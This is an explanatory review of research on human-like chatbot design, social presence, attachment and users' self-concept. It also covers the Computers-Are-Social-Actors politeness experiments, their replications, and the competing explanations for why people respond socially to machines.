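# Human-like design in AI systems, social presence and the user's sense of self: what the evidence shows

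## The main concepts and how they are studied

Developers give many conversational AI systems human-like features, such as names, voices, a friendly manner and the use of "I". Researchers in psychology, marketing and human–computer interaction (the study of how people use computing systems) study whether these features lead users to see the software as something like a person, grow attached to it or think differently about themselves. Much of the theory comes from older work on how people relate to partners, friends, pets and brands.

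A developer might name a chatbot Nora and design it to say "I", remember that a user had a job interview on Tuesday, and ask warmly on Wednesday how it went. The user may start to think of Nora as a little like a person, and chatting with Nora may feel like company. Nora's sense of humour may seem close to the user's own. After some months, the user may turn to Nora on bad evenings and feel upset when the service is down. Eventually, the user may see Nora as part of who they are.

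The core of this sequence comes from Alabed, Javornik and Gregory-Smith (2022), in *AI anthropomorphism and its effect on users' self-congruence and self–AI integration*. They proposed that seeing an AI as human-like makes it seem to match the user's own self, and that this match can lead users to take the AI into their self-concept. Their paper was a theoretical framework and research agenda, so the sequence began as hypotheses. Other researchers have since studied the feeling of company and the emotional bond, and they disagree about where the bond belongs in the sequence.

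### Design and attribution

Nora's name and warm replies are *anthropomorphic design*, human-like features that a builder deliberately gives a system. The user's belief that Nora is kind or cares about the interview is *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human traits or mental states to something that is not human.

The literature often uses "anthropomorphism" both for human-like design and for people's attribution of human qualities to a system. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) lists definitions from a decade of research. Most describe an attribution, but at least one describes the human-like design of a robot. Curșeu and Radu (2026), in *Beyond the Machine*, distinguish three uses of the term: a property of the technology, a general tendency in people, and a perception of a particular system. Usage varies in robotics too. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and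 Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies that found seven definitions, though the most common practice was to give none. They suggest a separate word, anthropomimesis, for human-like design.

The distinction between human-like design and people's attribution of human qualities matters because either can occur without the other. A driver who pleads with a car on a cold morning is attributing a will to a machine that nobody designed to seem human. Human-like design can also fail to make people see a system as human-like. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), each participant encountered one of eight versions of an AI adviser. The most human-like was "David", with a photograph of a person and a conversational style, and the most machine-like was "bot#15789", with a picture of a PC and procedural language. One version with human-like wording scored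 0.572 points higher on perceived human-likeness than the fully machine-like version, and 0.650 points higher than a version with the human name and photograph but machine-like wording. These differences suggest that the name and photograph did not increase perceived human-likeness without human-like wording.

Chatbots built on large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they produce apologies, enthusiasm and "I feel" whether or not a designer asked for them. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) accordingly describes their human-like behaviour as partly designed and partly emergent. A survey experiment gives some idea of how human-like users find such chatbots to begin with. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with a version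 of GPT-4o. The researchers told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed the model not to pretend otherwise. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely human-like.

### The other concepts and their questionnaires

*Social presence* is the feeling of being with another social being during an interaction. The Artificial-Social-Agent questionnaire, a widely applicable instrument, measures it by asking respondents how far they agree that the agent "is a social entity". *Mandarin Chinese Translation of Artificial-Social-Agent Questionnaire Instrument* (2023) gives the items in English and Chinese. Another part of the questionnaire, intended to measure human-like behaviour, asks whether the agent "behaves like a real person". The two concepts are distinct, since a dog is a social being but does not behave like a person. However, respondents who have spent only ten minutes with an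 agent may not distinguish them when filling in the form.

A person's *self-concept* is their set of beliefs about what they are like, including their personality, abilities and appearance. Researchers can measure its content by having people rate their own traits, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*. They can also measure how clear and stable it is. *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* reproduces a typical item for this: "Generally speaking, I have a clear idea of who I am". Either measure can change without the other. For example, users who see themselves as introverts might become surer of that, or they might come to see themselves as extraverts and be just as sure as before.

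*Self-congruence* is the perceived match between an AI's character and the user's actual or ideal self. The measure comes from consumer research. In *The retail brand personality—Behavioral outcomes framework*, participants first imagined a shop as a person and then rated whether its personality "is a mirror image of how other people see me". The AI version replaces the shop with Nora.

*Attachment* is an emotional bond marked by seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort, and distress at their loss. In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) first borrowed a measure from research on human relationships, which has items such as "Who is the person you most like to spend time with?" They then wrote a scale specifically for AI. One of its items, as later researchers quote it, is "I often ask AI to show more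 feeling and affection".

The last concept in the chain is *self–AI integration*, the process by which users come to treat an AI as part of their self-concept. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) describes a range from "separated", where the AI remains a tool outside the self, to "merged", where the user no longer feels a boundary. He, Lee and Yao (2026), in *Beyond Overlap*, measure integration with pictures. For example, respondents choose which of seven pairs of circles, from nearly apart to nearly coinciding, best shows "me" and "AI". They compared this with a verbal scale of *AI identity*, the extent to which people regard using AI as integral to who they are, with items such as "Thinking about myself in relation to AI, I feel energized".

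Among Chinese university students, He and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the picture scale and AI identity, after correcting for measurement error, and of 0.47 between the picture scale and attachment. Squaring these correlations shows that the first pair of measures shares about half of its variation and the second about a fifth. The scales are not interchangeable, but they are similar enough that a correlation between neighbouring links of the chain may partly reflect similar questions. Sometimes one measure includes the other. *Loneliness to consumption intention* counts anthropomorphism as one of three components of the emotional bond with an AI companion. Using that score to test whether anthropomorphism leads to a bond would therefore produce a relationship even if anthropomorphism had no such effect.

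Researchers also disagree about the order of the links. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, reason that a strong attachment makes people more likely to see the AI as part of the self, whereas He and colleagues treat emotional attachment as a result of integrating AI into the self-concept. He and colleagues add that anthropomorphism and integration can each occur without the other, and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) supports them: users can enlarge their sense of self through an AI without seeing it as an agent capable of feeling. A programmer who thinks of a coding assistant as an extension of his or her own abilities, for example, may have made it part of the self without anthropomorphizing it.

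### Kinds of evidence

Randomly assigning a cue is the most direct way to find out what it does. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. One group used a chatbot with a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), an informal style and varying reply times. Another used a chatbot that showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third used one with both sets of cues, and a fourth used one with neither. Because assignment was random, the groups should differ only by chance in loneliness, age or fondness for technology, so a reliable difference in their answers must come from the cues. The combined version raised ratings of human-likeness overall. The rise was not statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan when each country was analysed separately, but with about 100 people per version in each country, the researchers could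 easily have missed a small effect.

Surveys can reach people whom a short experiment cannot, such as those who have used a companion app for months. Liu and colleagues surveyed 612 people in mainland China and found that more frequent use went with stronger attachment (a standardised coefficient of 0.44, meaning that one standard deviation more use went with 0.44 of a standard deviation more attachment). Frequent use may build attachment, attachment may lead people to open the app more often, or loneliness may increase both. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

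Before writing their questionnaire, Liu and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used such apps continuously for at least six months, to refine their definitions and questions. Interviews with ten people can reveal experiences that researchers had not thought to ask about, but they cannot show how common those experiences are.

A field experiment keeps the random assignment but takes place in people's ordinary lives. This makes it useful for studying the later links in the chain, since attachment takes longer than four minutes to form. However, researchers have less control over what participants do, and some participants drop out. Trials that last for weeks also partly address the problem of short exposure, and He and colleagues cite one that ran for 21 days.

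In any study design, researchers must choose between a *self-report measure*, which records what people say about themselves or the AI, and a *behavioural measure*, which records what they do. The choice of measure can change the result. On rating scales, 75% of participants in the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rated the chatbot as conscious. When the same people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote instead about the flow of the conversation and the speed of the replies. Many of the 75% had probably formed no view on machine consciousness until they had to rate it.

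*Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports that, in three workshops with qualitative researchers, how participants described their stance toward a chatbot often differed from how they treated it. For example, a person can call a chatbot a tool and still apologise to it for a late reply.

Behavioural measures also need interpretation. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people wrote more to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one. But that chatbot also wrote more, which may partly explain why people did. The researchers measured trust using a game with real incentives, in which each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to both versions.

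### How large an effect is

Researchers compare results from different scales by converting them into an *effect size d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's mean. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues supplies numbers for a worked example. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in six countries, among them Brazil and Nigeria, gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 for human-likeness, with a standard deviation of 1.19. Participants in the other four, among them Germany and Japan, gave it 3.29, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Combining the two standard deviations by group size gives about 1.22, so

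d = (3.98 − 3.29) / 1.22 = 0.57.

That is a medium effect, but the formula works on any two groups and does not show what caused the difference. The researchers did not assign people to countries. They also formed the two clusters after seeing which countries scored high, so a sizeable gap between the clusters is unsurprising.

Effects are smaller when the design is randomly assigned. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, the 0.572-point gain over the fully machine-like adviser corresponds to a d of 0.35. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of people given the better version would rate it above the machine-like version's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The combined cues in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment raised human-likeness by 0.386 points, a d of roughly 0.32. In the same experiment, the effect on how much people wrote was 0.25, and the effect on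 trust in the game was 0.002.

### Mediation

According to the chain of effects, the cue works through the user's perception that the AI is human-like. Researchers test such claims about intermediate steps with *mediation analysis*. Suppose an experimenter gives half the participants the human-like Nora and the other half a plain version, then has everyone rate Nora's human-likeness and their own attachment on five-point scales. The analysis has two paths.

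- Path *a* runs from the cue to the mediator. The human-like version raises ratings of human-likeness by 0.4 points, so *a* = 0.4.
- Path *b* runs from the mediator to the outcome. Among people who met the same version, each extra point of human-likeness goes with 0.5 points more attachment, so *b* = 0.5.

The indirect effect is the product, *a* × *b* = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the human-like version raised attachment by 0.20 points in total, the analyst would conclude that perceived human-likeness accounts for the whole increase.

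That conclusion may be wrong. The experimenter randomly assigned each participant a version of Nora, which protects the estimates of path *a* and the total effect from confounding, but did not assign how human-like each participant found Nora. Within each version, participants who gave high ratings may differ from the rest in ways that also affect attachment, such as how lonely they are. The averages below, invented for illustration, describe a case in which perceived human-likeness has no influence on attachment.

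| | Plain version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Less lonely users | human-likeness 3.0, attachment 2.0 | human-likeness 3.4, attachment 2.2 |
| Lonelier users | human-likeness 4.0, attachment 2.5 | human-likeness 4.4, attachment 2.7 |

Here the human-like version raises attachment by 0.2 points through something other than perceived human-likeness, perhaps because warm replies are pleasant. Loneliness separately raises human-likeness ratings by one point and attachment ratings by half a point. An analyst who did not measure loneliness would compare people within each version and find that each extra point of human-likeness goes with half a point more attachment. The analyst would then report the same figures as before (*a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.20), although the true indirect effect is zero.

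This problem is common in published studies. Li and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss personal or non-personal topics with a chatbot, and found that people whose self-descriptions had moved closer to the chatbot's measured personality enjoyed the conversation more. They explained the link by two mediators, which were how accurately people read the chatbot's personality and how far they felt they shared an inner state with it. But the study randomized only the topic, not the mediators or the change in self-description, and participants who were simply enjoying the chat might well have reported more of a shared state. The 21-day trial that He and colleagues cite has the same gap, because its mediator, the level of anthropomorphism, was not randomly assigned either. Liu and colleagues tested their mediating pathways on a single survey, without random assignment to protect either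 path.

Researchers who measure loneliness can compare equally lonely users, but this removes only the confounders they measured. A stronger test would vary how human the chatbot seems and keep everything else about it the same. This is hard because the wording that makes Nora seem human also tends to make Nora better company.

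## The Computers-Are-Social-Actors experiments and their replications

The computers in this field's first experiments had almost no human-like features, so the experiments avoided the problem of human-like wording also making a chatbot better company. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford University reported that people using plain desktop computers followed the same social rules as they would with a person. The group's thesis, *Computers Are Social Actors* (CASA), is that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Much of the later research on chatbots, robots and voice assistants builds on this thesis.

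Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, cited 35 studies, extended the thesis to television and film, and summed it up as "media equal real life". They claimed that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", and said they had seen this in children, college students, business people and technology experts. They argued that the response is evolutionary, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, and the brain still treats social behaviour as a sign of one. They thought that people can remind themselves that a machine is only a machine, but that this takes effort and is hard to keep up.

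In the Computers-Are-Social-Actors experiments, researchers took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again.

### The politeness experiment

The best-known use of the recipe starts from the rule of manners that people usually give a kinder answer about a dinner when the friend who cooked it asks than when someone else does. Nass and his colleagues tested whether people would also answer more kindly when a computer asked about itself. Heyselaar (2023) later reran the experiment from the original scripts and describes the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

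Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, the student said how much they already knew about it. Students believed that the computer used these answers to choose further facts from a stock of 1,000, which made the session feel like an interaction, but everyone read the same 20 facts in the same order.

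The students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer told every student that the same eight answers were correct, whatever the student had chosen. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it clear that the polite response was to agree.

Finally, the students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "friendly" and "helpful". Some entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them, and others on an identical computer in another room. Everything before the ratings had been the same for both groups.

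The experimenters took care to exclude human-like cues. The computer had no face or voice. They wrote its text using "this computer" and never "I", addressed the student as "you" and never by name, and left out any word that suggested a self or emotions. The students were also unlikely to be naive about computers, since all of them used one daily and many wrote programs.

Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, as expected if politeness pushes people towards the same friendly reply. Reeves and Nass reported that every participant denied having been polite to a computer, and took this as a sign that the response was unconscious. They found the same pattern when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and again when the computers spoke, though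 the voices did not make the effect larger.

Accounts of the experiment differ a little. Reeves and Nass describe 22 people and a second computer across the room, while Heyselaar gives ten people per condition and a computer in a different room. Either way, the sample was tiny. Heyselaar reports a *t* statistic of 3.5 for the difference between the groups, and with ten people in each this converts to

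d = 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.6.

An effect of this size would put about 94% of the students who answered on the same computer above the average of the other group. It is about five times as large as the 0.32 effect that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' most human-like chatbot had on ratings of human-likeness. It would be surprising if a line of text reading "this computer" had so much more influence than that chatbot did.

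The small sample helps to explain the figure. With ten people per group, a difference reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only if d is at least 0.94, which is a large effect. If the true effect were 0.5, fewer than one in five such studies would detect it, and each of those would estimate it at nearly twice its true size or more. The 95% confidence interval around the original estimate runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6, so the experiment gave some evidence that people are polite to computers but very little information about how polite they are.

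### Modesty, teams, voices and favours

The group used the same method to test many other social rules. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) tested the idea that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. Computer-literate participants judged praise for a computer to be more valid and friendlier when it came from another computer than when the computer praised itself. They also treated different voices as distinct agents, even when the voices came from the same computer.

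In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) borrowed two techniques psychologists use to make people feel like a team. One is a shared label, such as a badge with the team's name, and the other is a shared fate, in which each member's reward depends on how the whole group does. The researchers asked 56 students to rank 12 objects, including a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on the objects with a computer. The software derived the computer's ranking from the student's own, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement.

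Half the students heard that they and the "blue computer" formed the "blue team", and the rest heard that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". In each group, half expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half expected to be evaluated on their own work alone.

Students who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates, saw it as more similar to themselves and rated its information as better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. These effects were large, and the published statistics correspond to a d of about 0.6 for friendliness, 0.9 for the change in rankings and 1.4 for cooperation. The team label had no detectable effect on any of the seven outcomes.

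Nass and colleagues presented the experiment as support for CASA, but the evidence is weaker than they suggested. A student who shares an evaluation with a computer has a practical reason to cooperate with it, whether or not it seems like a person. A team label gives no such reason, but labels can be enough to create team feeling between people, so CASA predicted that the label would work with computers too. Nass and colleagues replied that labels might also fail between people who know that they do not depend on each other. That may be true, but the experiment had no human pairs to test it. Some later summaries do not distinguish the effect of a shared evaluation from that of a label. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), for example, lists favouritism towards computers on one's own team among the established CASA findings.

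To test for gender stereotyping, the group gave a computer tutor a male or a female voice. Tourangeau (2001) cites their conclusion that a voice on a computer is enough to trigger gender stereotypes. Carolus and colleagues later repeated the design with smartphones, which presented facts about technology and about love and relationships in a male or a female voice. According to Schneider's *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (2022), female participants rated the male-voiced phone as more competent and knowledgeable, but men did not. The original experiment had reported stereotyping by both sexes.

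The reciprocity experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants used a computer that helped them with a web search, and were then asked to help either the same computer or a different one with a task involving colours. They did more for the computer that had helped them. The design is good because both groups had just received the same help and should have been in the same mood. In a version run in Japan, participants also returned the favour to a second computer, provided it was the same brand as the first.

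The group reported similar results for flattery and, in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), for computers with dominant or submissive personalities. But a general weakness of the method is that it compares one computer with another. It can show that a social rule has some influence on how people treat computers, but not that the influence is as strong as it is between people. The claim that "media equal real life" implies that it is. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) did compare computers with people, and found that participants tried harder to impress an interviewer they thought was human than a computer interviewer.

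### The direct replication

Heyselaar ran the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, almost thirty years after the original. In 2022, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, 132 participants used an ordinary Dell desktop and went through the same 20 facts, the same test and the same self-praise from the computer. Then 74 rated the computer on that same machine, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

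The answers averaged 5.7 in both groups and varied about equally. The effect size was −0.03.

Heyselaar chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval around the new estimate runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 and does not overlap with the interval around the original estimate. The data therefore rule out an effect near 1.6 for these participants. A small effect of 0.2 remains possible, but an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 800 people.

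Heyselaar tested only one social rule and says that the others need their own direct replications. Still, politeness was the field's standard example, and Reeves and Nass had claimed that everyone shows the response and that it does not wear off with experience. If so, participants who grew up with computers should have shown it as clearly as the Stanford students did.

### Phones, robots and smart speakers

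Looser tests had been casting doubt on the politeness effect for two decades. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) had 25 people do tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone and then say what they liked and disliked about it. People named fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what the politeness effect predicts. Their opinions seemed to depend mainly on how well they had done at the tasks. Chiasson (2004) tested praise, team formation and politeness with children and found little evidence for the media equation, although Reeves and Nass had expressly said it applied to them.

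Other results were mixed. Hoffmann and colleagues had 63 people evaluate a life-sized virtual character called Max. People rated Max's competence higher when Max asked them than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room, but three other scales showed no difference. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula, with 72 participants, found that ratings did not differ significantly by which computer asked for them, but did differ by which website asked. In a smartphone version by Carolus and colleagues, 108 people gave practically the same ratings on the phone they had just used as on another test phone, but were more critical when they answered on their own phone.

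FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the politeness experiment, by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. It omits Heyselaar's attempt. Leichtmann and Nitsch expected robots to produce a stronger effect than desktops because robots offer more social cues. Their participants, 107 students at a German military university, each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper gestured and asked about pets and favourite colours. Afterwards, either a tablet computer, a different humanoid robot or Pepper itself read out the evaluation questions.

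On a five-point scale, the students rated Pepper's likability at 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was significant. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two robots. Sample size explains the tablet result less easily. Students reported a stronger feeling of company when Pepper asked the questions than when the tablet did (d = 0.72), but they didn't rate Pepper as more likable.

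The main evidence on the other side comes from Schneider, who adapted four of the classic studies to smart speakers, with 407 participants in total, and reported support for CASA in every one. In the politeness experiment, an Amazon Echo asked 100 students about university life. It then thanked them, blamed them for giving unusable answers, or apologised for possibly misunderstanding them. Each student rated the device twice, first aloud to the Echo and then in writing at a separate computer. The ratings given to the Echo were about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.28). The gap was clear in ratings of friendliness but absent in ratings of competence.

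Something other than politeness to the Echo may explain the difference. Every student rated the device aloud first and in writing second, so the difference could come from speaking rather than typing, or from answering the same questions again after a long questionnaire. People may be uncomfortable saying a low score out loud, whoever is asking. Schneider could have controlled for order by having half the students start at the computer, and for speech versus writing by using a second speaker.

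In the reciprocity experiment, 66 participants completed more optional tasks for a speaker that had helped them than for one that had been unhelpful. This may not show reciprocity, because good service may put people in a better mood and make them readier to do extra work for anyone. The original experiment ruled this out by helping every participant and then varying which computer asked for the favour.

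The table gives the politeness results for which an effect size is available. A positive d means people were kinder when the device asked about itself.

| Study | Device | People | Compared with | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | desktop | 20 | identical desktop | 1.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | virtual character | 63 | questionnaire in the same room | 0.66 (competence only) |
| Carolus and colleagues | smartphone | 108 | another test phone | 0.02 |
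| | | | participant's own phone | 0.57 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | humanoid robot | 107 | another robot | 0.41 (likability), 0.07 (quality of interaction) |
| | | | tablet | −0.06 (likability), −0.38 (quality of interaction) |
| Schneider | smart speaker | 100 | written questionnaire on a computer | 0.28 |
| Heyselaar | desktop | 132 | identical desktop | −0.03 |

No later study comes close to the original figure. Averaging the numbers would not help much, because the studies compared different things and several reported more than one outcome. If a politeness effect exists, it is probably small and appears only in some situations.

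### Did people change, or was the effect never there?

The simplest explanation is that the original result was largely luck. The sample was small, the finding was striking, and journals preferred positive results. This combination is common in social psychology, and many famous effects from that period have shrunk or vanished in larger studies. Defenders of CASA have offered other explanations, which are worth considering because they affect what to expect from chatbots.

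Heyselaar raises the possibility that participants, used to devices sharing data, may have assumed that whatever they typed next door would reach the computer that had taught them. They would then have been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Ratings given on the same computer barely changed between the two studies (5.6 and 5.7), while ratings given on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had just stopped being polite, we would expect ratings on the same computer to have fallen. However, the studies took place three decades apart, with different machines and students from different countries, and 5.7 may just be what the Dutch participants honestly thought.

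A paper questionnaire could have helped settle the matter, because participants could be sure that the computer had no access to their answers. The original researchers had included one. Heyselaar left it out on the grounds that people might answer differently on paper anyway. That is a fair concern, but no other condition gave participants the same certainty.

Some of the other results also suggest that people do not always treat each machine as a separate social actor. In 1993 a new voice was enough to make the same computer seem like a different actor, in Japan the brand mattered, and for Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula's participants the website mattered more than the computer. Today, two identical desktops running the same program may count as one actor. But this defence of CASA gives up part of the theory. Reeves and Nass had described an automatic reaction to the machine in front of the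 user, whereas someone who is polite because data might pass between computers is reasoning, however quickly, about how computers work.

Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mostly for word processing and e-mail, and a machine that taught them and then commented on its own performance was a new experience. Heyselaar points out that researchers have found social responses to a car navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and the voice assistant Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Enthusiasm for new devices does fade. In one study Heyselaar cites, people who talked with a social chatbot over three weeks liked it less with each conversation.

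But enthusiasm alone cannot explain the original result. Both groups of students had used the same new computer, so enthusiasm for it should have raised both sets of ratings. Novelty would have to make people polite, not just enthusiastic, and nobody has shown that it does. Devices also seem to have been classed as new or old to fit the results. Few people can have been used to chatbots in 2003. None of the participants in the study by Goldstein and colleagues had ever used a handheld computer, and only five of Leichtmann and Nitsch's 107 had been in a robot experiment before, yet neither group was polite to the device. Half of Schneider's participants had never used a voice assistant, and they responded to the Echo's good or bad manners much as experienced users did. The novelty argument would be more convincing if someone measured how new a device felt to people before testing whether they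 were polite to it.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a related proposal that people at first apply the rules they use with other people to machines, then develop separate rules for machines with practice. This might explain a finding by Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), that politeness towards an AI declines during a conversation, and faster than it does between people. Reeves and Nass, by contrast, had stressed that their participants' politeness lasted the whole session. If the proposal is right, regular chatbot users would still behave socially in some ways, but researchers could no longer predict how by taking a finding about people and replacing one of the people with a machine.

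The most common reply is that a bare desktop is a poor stand-in for a chatbot. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) interprets Heyselaar's result as a sign that the threshold for social responses has risen because people now know more about technology. On this reading, a generic text box no longer triggers a social response, but something with a stronger identity might. *The User-In-Context Framework* adds that the classic experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots are personalised and carry information over between sessions. A lack of politeness towards a desktop therefore doesn't show that people aren't polite to a chatbot that says "I" and remembers their job interview.

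*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and send more advanced social cues than a desktop could. This is a reasonable point about the limits of the replication, but it is not evidence that the effect exists for chatbots. Where researchers have added social cues, the results have been discouraging. The robot Pepper talked, gestured and told jokes, but people were not clearly more polite to it. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added features such as pictures and voices to automated interviews to see whether people would present themselves in a better light. In three studies with more than 1,000 people each, they found one very small effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of an experiment on chatbots' conversational tone, found generally smaller effects than the original.

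A raised threshold would also narrow the theory considerably. The original experiments were impressive because the computers were so plain, and Reeves and Nass concluded that "people don't need much of a cue to respond socially". If the necessary cue depends on the decade and on what users know about technology, the response is neither universal nor fixed by evolution. The theory would then support only the more modest view that some people treat some machines socially in some circumstances, and researchers would still need to find out which people, machines and circumstances those are.

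The politeness experiment would be easy to update for chatbots. Users could spend a week with the chatbot Nora and then rate it in one of three ways: to Nora itself, to an unrelated company's chatbot, or on an anonymous paper form. With about 175 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups.

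## Why people respond socially to machines: the competing explanations

The size of the politeness effect is uncertain, but some people thank voice assistants, name their cars and rate chatbots as human-like. A user of the chatbot Nora might apologise for replying late. Researchers have offered four main explanations for such behaviour. The user may be following a habit without thinking, may see Nora as somewhat like a person, may be thinking of the people who made Nora, or may have learned a way of dealing with chatbots that differs from dealing with people. More than one explanation could apply to the same user, but they lead to different predictions about who will respond socially and when.

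### Mindlessness

The standard explanation within CASA is that social cues trigger habits. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who doubted that people outside the laboratory think about what they are doing as often as psychologists assume. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the favour was small (five pages), 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the only reason given was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Langer and colleagues concluded that people had recognised the form of a justified request and complied without considering its content. When the favour was 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none, so people seem to have paid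 more attention when agreeing meant a longer wait.

Nass and Moon applied this to computers. Over years of dealing with others, people learn *social scripts*, remembered sequences of behaviour for familiar situations such as ordering a drink. A computer that uses language or does a teacher's job cues one of these scripts. The user then follows it, "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer". On this account, people apologise to Nora for much the same reason that they say "you too" to a waiter who tells them to enjoy their meal.

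The habits people apply to machines need not involve manners. Nass and Moon also describe an experiment in which participants thought a television set presented as a specialist provided better content than one presented as a generalist. People usually do well to trust specialists, and the participants seem to have extended that rule to television sets.

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation for such results. They defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", and their participants plainly held no such belief. When asked, participants denied that computers warranted social treatment. Nass and Moon also saw no evidence that computer experts were immune, although experts should be the least likely to mistake a computer for a person. They also rejected the idea that participants were being social on purpose.

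Participants' denials that they were polite to a computer are weaker evidence of mindlessness than they seem. They may have been polite without noticing, or they may not have been polite at all. Mindlessness is needed to explain the denials only if the politeness was real, which Heyselaar's failed replication puts in doubt.

The definition is also narrow. Someone can feel that Nora is friendly without forming a considered belief that she is, and many researchers would call that anthropomorphism too. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar (2012) asked whether anthropomorphism might itself be mindless. Their participants denied that an interactive website was human-like but still described it with words such as "friendly" and "personal". Kim and Sundar treated the denial as a conscious belief and the adjectives as evidence of a mindless response. However, choosing an adjective on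 a questionnaire also takes some thought, and people call a hotel lobby friendly without treating it as a person.

Langer's experiment is itself weak evidence for mindlessness. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reports that it had been cited more than 1,500 times, sometimes quite unsceptically. But Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same method and found that people at copying machines complied less when the person asking could have controlled the reason for the request. They could only have made that distinction if they had listened to the reason.

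If social responses are mindless, people should show them more when they are paying less attention. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) describes Eun-Ju Lee's test of this prediction with computers that flatter their users. Participants with less attention to spare became more suspicious of the computer's feedback, the opposite of what mindlessness predicts. Less analytical thinkers did respond more to flattery, but Lee cautioned that thinking less analytically is not the same as being mindless.

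Lee's results also make it hard to argue that people respond socially because a machine seems human. Adding a cartoon character made the computer more attractive and trustworthy without making its flattery more effective. In *How speech type and users' cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), Lee compared a recorded human voice with a synthetic one. Participants liked the computer with the human voice better and followed its suggestions more often, but its flattery was no more effective.

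Xu and colleagues then tried a different approach, with 834 people and 14 technologies that included hardcover books, televisions and smart speakers. They randomly assigned people to two groups. One group first identified the social cues that each technology offered, such as a voice or gestures. They then compared technologies in pairs and judged how much the two differed, for instance in making them feel that they and the technology were communicating. The other group judged the pairs without identifying the cues first. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if the two groups' judgements matched, the second group must have been processing the cues mindlessly. The judgements matched very closely, with correlations of 0.94 for social presence and 0.90 for trustworthiness.

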